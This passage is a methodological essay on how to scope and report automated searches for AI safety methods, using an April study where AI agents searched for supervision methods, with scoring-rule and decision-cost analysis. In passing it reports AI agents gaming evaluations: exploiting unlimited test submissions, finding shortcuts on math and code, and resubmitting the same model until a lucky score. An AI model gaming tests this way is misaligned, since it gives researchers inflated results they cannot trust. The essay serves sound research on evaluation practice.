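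Most methods outside adversarial robustness don't involve an attacker, but they still need a stated scope. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their environment, recommends describing the operating conditions of non-adversarial tests "without inventing an attacker". The conditions it lists include the training and test distributions, the model version and how much the environment varies.

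Setting the method's scope in advance would have made the April study's failure on code easier to interpret. The failure would have refuted a claim that the method works on any task with two possible answers, but perhaps not a claim limited to tasks where the strong model's unaided choices are good.

Like researchers in adversarial robustness, people who develop safety methods can be tempted to set the scope of their claims for convenience. A team could restrict its claim to the one small model and the kind of chat data it had searched on, and nobody would ever refute it. Gilmer and colleagues ask security researchers to motivate their rules with at least one real system. Developers of safety methods could similarly name a use within the scope they claim.

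Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who claims general robustness to test their methods on rotations, common kinds of image damage and random noise, without training on them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest withholding whole families of changes during development, which would make them far holdouts.

Testers should test a safety method within its scope as hard as they would test an adversarial defense, and ideally they should have no stake in the method. For a method against sycophancy, they might look for the subjects, wordings and kinds of user on which it does worst. But most claims about safety methods concern averages, so a single sycophantic answer doesn't refute a claim that a method closed half the headroom. To refute it, testers have to show that the average across the scope is too low or, if the claim covers each class of conversation, find a whole class where the gain is missing.

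Testers who search many subjects for the one where a method does worst can overfit, because the worst result will look bad partly by chance. They need fresh conversations on that subject to confirm the failure. An attacker who finds a misclassified image usually doesn't need such a check, because an ordinary classifier will misclassify the same image every time.

### A new model family is not an adversary

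Developers choose a model family's training data and design for reasons other than defeating a safety method. Failure on one new family therefore refutes a claim that the method works on every family, but not a claim that it works on most.

Even a rare weakness may also be serious when there is an attacker, because an attacker who finds one damaging input can use it repeatedly. By contrast, if a method fails on one model family in twenty, developers who test it on their own model before relying on it can discover the failure and use something else.

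The larger difference is that a pixel limit gives the size of a change as a number. A higher limit allows every change that a lower one does, so a classifier that resists every change of up to 0.03 also resists every change of up to 0.02. "Unseen model families" has no agreed measure like this, because families differ in several ways at once and there is no standard way to combine those differences. Success on a 9-billion-parameter model from one company therefore doesn't guarantee success on a 4-billion-parameter model from another.

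*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the earlier problem of small changes to an image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that attack success rates under different threat models aren't directly comparable. Transfer rates aren't directly comparable either when one team's "new family" is closely related to the original model and another team's is more distant.

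A precondition can sometimes replace the missing measure. For example, people can check whether the model's unaided choices are at least 70% accurate on any family for which they have some correct answers. Unlike a pixel limit, which only defines which changes count, the precondition is also a guess about why the method works.

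## What to report under each verdict

The second April method did well on chat, recovered 0.75 of the performance gap on math and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues could make at least three different claims about these scores, depending on why the method failed.

### Three reports on one method

If the search overfitted, a score on fresh data from the development source should replace the headline. Suppose the team drew new chat pairs and the method recovered only 0.20 of the gap on them. The report could then read:

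> On new chat pairs, the method recovered 0.20 of the performance gap (95% interval 0.08 to 0.32). This result replaces the much higher score from our search, which overfitted its development data.

If the interval included zero, the team would have to withdraw its claim of improvement. But overfitting probably doesn't explain the real method's failure, because a method that had only fitted the chat questions would not have recovered three quarters of the gap on math.

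If the method has a limited scope, the team can keep the score but should restrict the claim to a condition that users can check:

> The method works on two-choice tasks when the untrained strong model's choices are more accurate than the weak teacher's labels. Chat and math met this condition, and code did not. We used the condition to predict the results on six new datasets, three of which did not meet it, and all six predictions were correct.

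Nobody has published such predictions, and without them the condition is a guess made after one failure.

While the cause is unresolved, the report should give the good and bad results side by side:

> The method was one of the best on chat, where the agents could see their scores. It recovered 0.75 of the gap on math and made results worse on code. The strong model's unaided predictions were much weaker on code, but we have not tested whether this caused the failure.

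This is the report that the April evidence supports. It mentions the measured difference between math and code, which other researchers will want to know about, without calling it the cause. If the abstract mentions the success on math, it should also mention the failure on code.

The top method helped on both new tasks, so there is no failure to explain. The report should still give the results for math (0.94) and code (0.47) separately, because their average, 0.71, is far from both.

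### How four accounts described the April results

In the body of their report, Wen and colleagues come close to the unresolved version. They write that the second idea worked on math but failed on code, and they only "suspect" a reason for the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. But in their opening summary they write that the agents outperform human researchers and that automating this kind of research already seems practical, without mentioning code or Sonnet 4. In the introduction they present 0.97 as a score on a held-out test set. They explain only later, in a passage about cheating, that unlimited submissions had turned that test set into a validation set.

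Anthropic's summary for general readers includes the failure on code but leaves out the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, and it apparently names the wrong method for that trial.

*Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, an article in The Decoder, says in its headline that the results then "vanished in production". The article gives the half-point figure and explains that a better way of measuring the model's preferences might have helped. But it omits the second method's failure on code and the fact that the top method's 0.47 was double the human baseline. "Vanished" also suggests that a gain of 0.97 fell to nothing, although the production trial probably used a different method. The Decoder calls the method in that trial the "winning method", an error that may come from Anthropic's summary.

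Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* said that the models had "essentially overfit" to their test environment. The April study did not establish this, because it had no fresh chat data to test for overfitting.

Titles can state a scope too. The title of one version of the August paper by Chen and colleagues says that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures", while the title of another says they can mitigate "well-characterized" ones. The second title is more accurate because the paper's list of limitations restricts the results to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The list also states that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

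Overly broad claims are common in research on AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category, though each paper tested particular models. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the tests.

### Stating the limits in advance

To address the same problem in psychology, *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) recommends that every empirical paper include a statement of which populations its findings should apply to, and why. The statement covers the participants, materials, procedures and historical context. Few papers include one. Only 19.4% of 919 brain-imaging studies from 2019 identified a target population, according to an analysis described in the Association for Psychological Science's *New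 Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*.

One of their examples is a study of bridge players, who overestimated how well they would do in each session but remembered their past results accurately. According to the statement for this study, the same pattern should appear in other games where people regularly face the same opponents, though it may require a game of both luck and skill. If a later study found no such pattern in a game without luck, readers would know that the researchers had anticipated this limit.

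For a method search, the participants become models and the materials become datasets and prompts. The procedures include any retuning, and the historical context becomes the model version. Before testing the second April method on code, the team could have written:

> We expect the method to work on other two-choice tasks if the strong model's unaided choices are more accurate than the weak teacher's labels. Users may retune settings but should keep every component. We have tested one pair of models and do not know whether the method works on much larger ones.

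With this on record, the failure on code would have refuted the team's claim only if the strong model was more accurate than the teacher there.

Simons and his co-authors suggest ending each statement with a standard sentence saying that the researchers have no reason to think the results depend on anything else. A team reporting a method search usually can't write this truthfully. The search selected the method because it did well on particular models and data, which is a reason to expect it to depend on them. The team should list what it tested and treat everything else as unknown.

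The timing of the statement matters because people interpret differences flexibly once they know a result. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), by the same researchers, argues that this flexibility can make it impossible to settle afterwards whether a study was a direct replication. The statistics blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* says that authors sometimes seem to remember the conditions on a finding only after someone fails to replicate it.

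Researchers who admit the limits of their findings may lose attention to those who don't. Simons and colleagues argue that journals can remove this disadvantage by requiring all researchers to state such limits. That requirement would help less in AI safety, where companies publish much of the research on their own websites.

### What a reader needs to know

Reporting standards for AI evaluations are recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Most of the new standards are for testing models, so teams that report on a method have to borrow from several.

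The most useful advice for searches is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the institutes they run. It recommends that evaluators who refine their procedure in stages record what they changed each time, why, and how the results moved. A log like this would show how many methods a search tried and which scores guided it. AI agents can produce it with almost no effort. Wen and colleagues note that their agents recorded every negative result and dead end by default, while human researchers usually publish only what worked.

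*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reports on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, reports should include measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and ablation results or a statement that there were none. Companies should also describe what evidence would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance.

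This standard suggests reporting the maximum score as well as the mean, because one dangerous answer may matter more than the average. The maximum is a cautious measure of a dangerous ability, but in a search for safety methods it is the most flattering score, so a report should lead with the average over several training runs.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied a reporting framework to more than 100,000 published scores. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from a single party. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. The cards leave decisions made before and during a run, such as pilot tests, to separate records like preregistrations.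 A team could therefore complete a card without revealing that it had tried 150 methods.

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a method search, and what Wen and colleagues and Anthropic provided for the April study.

| Information | April study |
|---|---|
| Every distant test, including failures | Two methods on math and code, and one on Sonnet 4 |
| Number of candidates tried | 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, rather than a count |
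| Who saw which scores, and when | Agents saw chat test scores throughout, and had found shortcuts on math and code |
| Adaptation allowed | Settings could change on math and code, but components could not |
| Intervals | Error bars for the human baselines, but only "within the noise floor" for Sonnet 4 |
| When the team stated the scope | After the failure on code |

This is better than most reports, but it has important gaps. For example, Wen and colleagues do not say which scores they used to guide the retuning on math and code. If they used the test scores, 0.94 and 0.47 are both somewhat too high.

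Readers also need to know what an interval covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That range describes how the model would do on similar questions. NIST separates this from accuracy on the fixed benchmark, which is a narrower claim. Neither figure covers other models or types of task, so a narrow interval for chat provides no information about performance on code.

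ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. This applies to both Anthropic studies, in which the company's researchers assessed agents built on its own models.

### Scoring a narrow method

Benchmark designers who combine several tests into one score have to decide how much credit a narrow method deserves. Suppose a narrow method closes 90% of the headroom on chat, math and science but only 2% on code, and its developers declared in advance that it was not meant for code. Suppose a broad method closes 50% on each of the four.

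| Scoring rule | Narrow method | Broad method |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 68 | 50 |
| Worst test | 2 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 35 | 50 |
| Average within the declared scope | 90 | 50 |

The narrow method wins under two of the rules and loses under the other two. Developers can also exploit each rule.

**Average.** An average can hide serious harm. If the narrow method scored −60 on code, its average would be 52.5, still ahead of the broad method. The average also depends on the mix of tests. Adding three more chat tests would raise the narrow method's original average from 68 to 77 without any change to the method.

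Judging a method by its **worst test** exposes harm but ignores every other result. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low, so a team can improve its expected result by running fewer tests. If each of the broad method's scores has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of four will average about 46, and the lowest of ten about 44.

The geometric mean suits a search like the August one, but it is less suited to ranking finished methods because it is so sensitive to scores near zero. If the narrow method scored 10 on code instead of 2, its geometric mean would rise from 35 to 52 and it would win. A code score of −1 would make the mean zero, while a score of +1 would make it 29. A developer could therefore gain 29 points by resubmitting the same model, as some of the August agents did, until a lucky evaluation put it just above the baseline.

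**Declared scope.** A team can get an excellent score under this rule by declaring a tiny scope, or by choosing the scope after seeing the results. To prevent this, the team should declare the scope before testing, and someone else should choose tests within it. The benchmark should also publish the method's coverage, which is the share of intended uses within the scope.

Coverage helps estimate how useful a narrow method is in practice. Suppose three quarters of the intended uses meet the condition and people do without the method elsewhere. The average gain is then 0.75 × 90, or 67.5. It is the same for the version that scores −60 on code, because nobody uses it there. People who couldn't recognize the unsuitable cases would use that version everywhere and average 52.5, so being able to check the condition adds 15 points.

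The calculation assumes that people can switch the method off for tasks outside its scope. They can do this with a lie detector, but retraining a model changes its behavior on every task. Unless the developer keeps the original model for those tasks, any harm on them should count in full.

A benchmark could use the geometric mean to guide a search and still publish every individual score. People choosing a method could then give the most weight to the tests that resemble their own use.

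### The cost of each mistake

If a team attributes a failure to limited scope when its search overfitted, it will tell people that the method is safe to use on chat, and they may remove another safeguard as a result. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will dismiss a method that works on chat, and chat users won't benefit from it.

Each mistake also misdirects later research. A team that wrongly diagnoses overfitting may collect more chat data and rerun the search, when it needs a method that works even when unaided predictions are poor. If it wrongly diagnoses a scope limit instead, it may spend months looking for the condition behind a gain that never existed.

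The better choice under uncertainty depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the method's gain was only overfitting, L the cost of relying on a useless method, and G the cost of discarding a good one. Keeping the method costs pL on average, and discarding it costs (1 − p)G, so a team should keep it if

p < G / (G + L)

If the method would add to existing safeguards, L might be about equal to G, and the team should keep the method unless overfitting is more likely than not. If it would replace a safeguard, L might be nine times G, and a 10% chance of overfitting is enough to justify leaving it out.

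Discarding a method is usually easier to reverse, provided the team publishes its code and logs, because someone can test it again later. People may not notice that a safeguard never worked until something gets past it. So L will often be larger than G for safety uses.

Testing on a fresh sample is usually better than acting on a guess. If the chance of overfitting is 20% and L is nine times G, discarding the method forgoes 0.8G on average. A test that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 0.8G, and scoring an existing method on a few thousand new chat pairs should cost far less.

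The second April method fails on code under either diagnosis. The study was meant to model people supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well. If a strong model's unaided choices are poor on those tasks too, an accurate scope statement would exclude the use the researchers wanted the method for. A much more capable model might make good choices there, and then the method could help.

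A report should state whether the intended use is within the method's scope, is outside it, or can't yet be classified. The April method's intended use can't yet be classified because the one trial on a production model was inconclusive.
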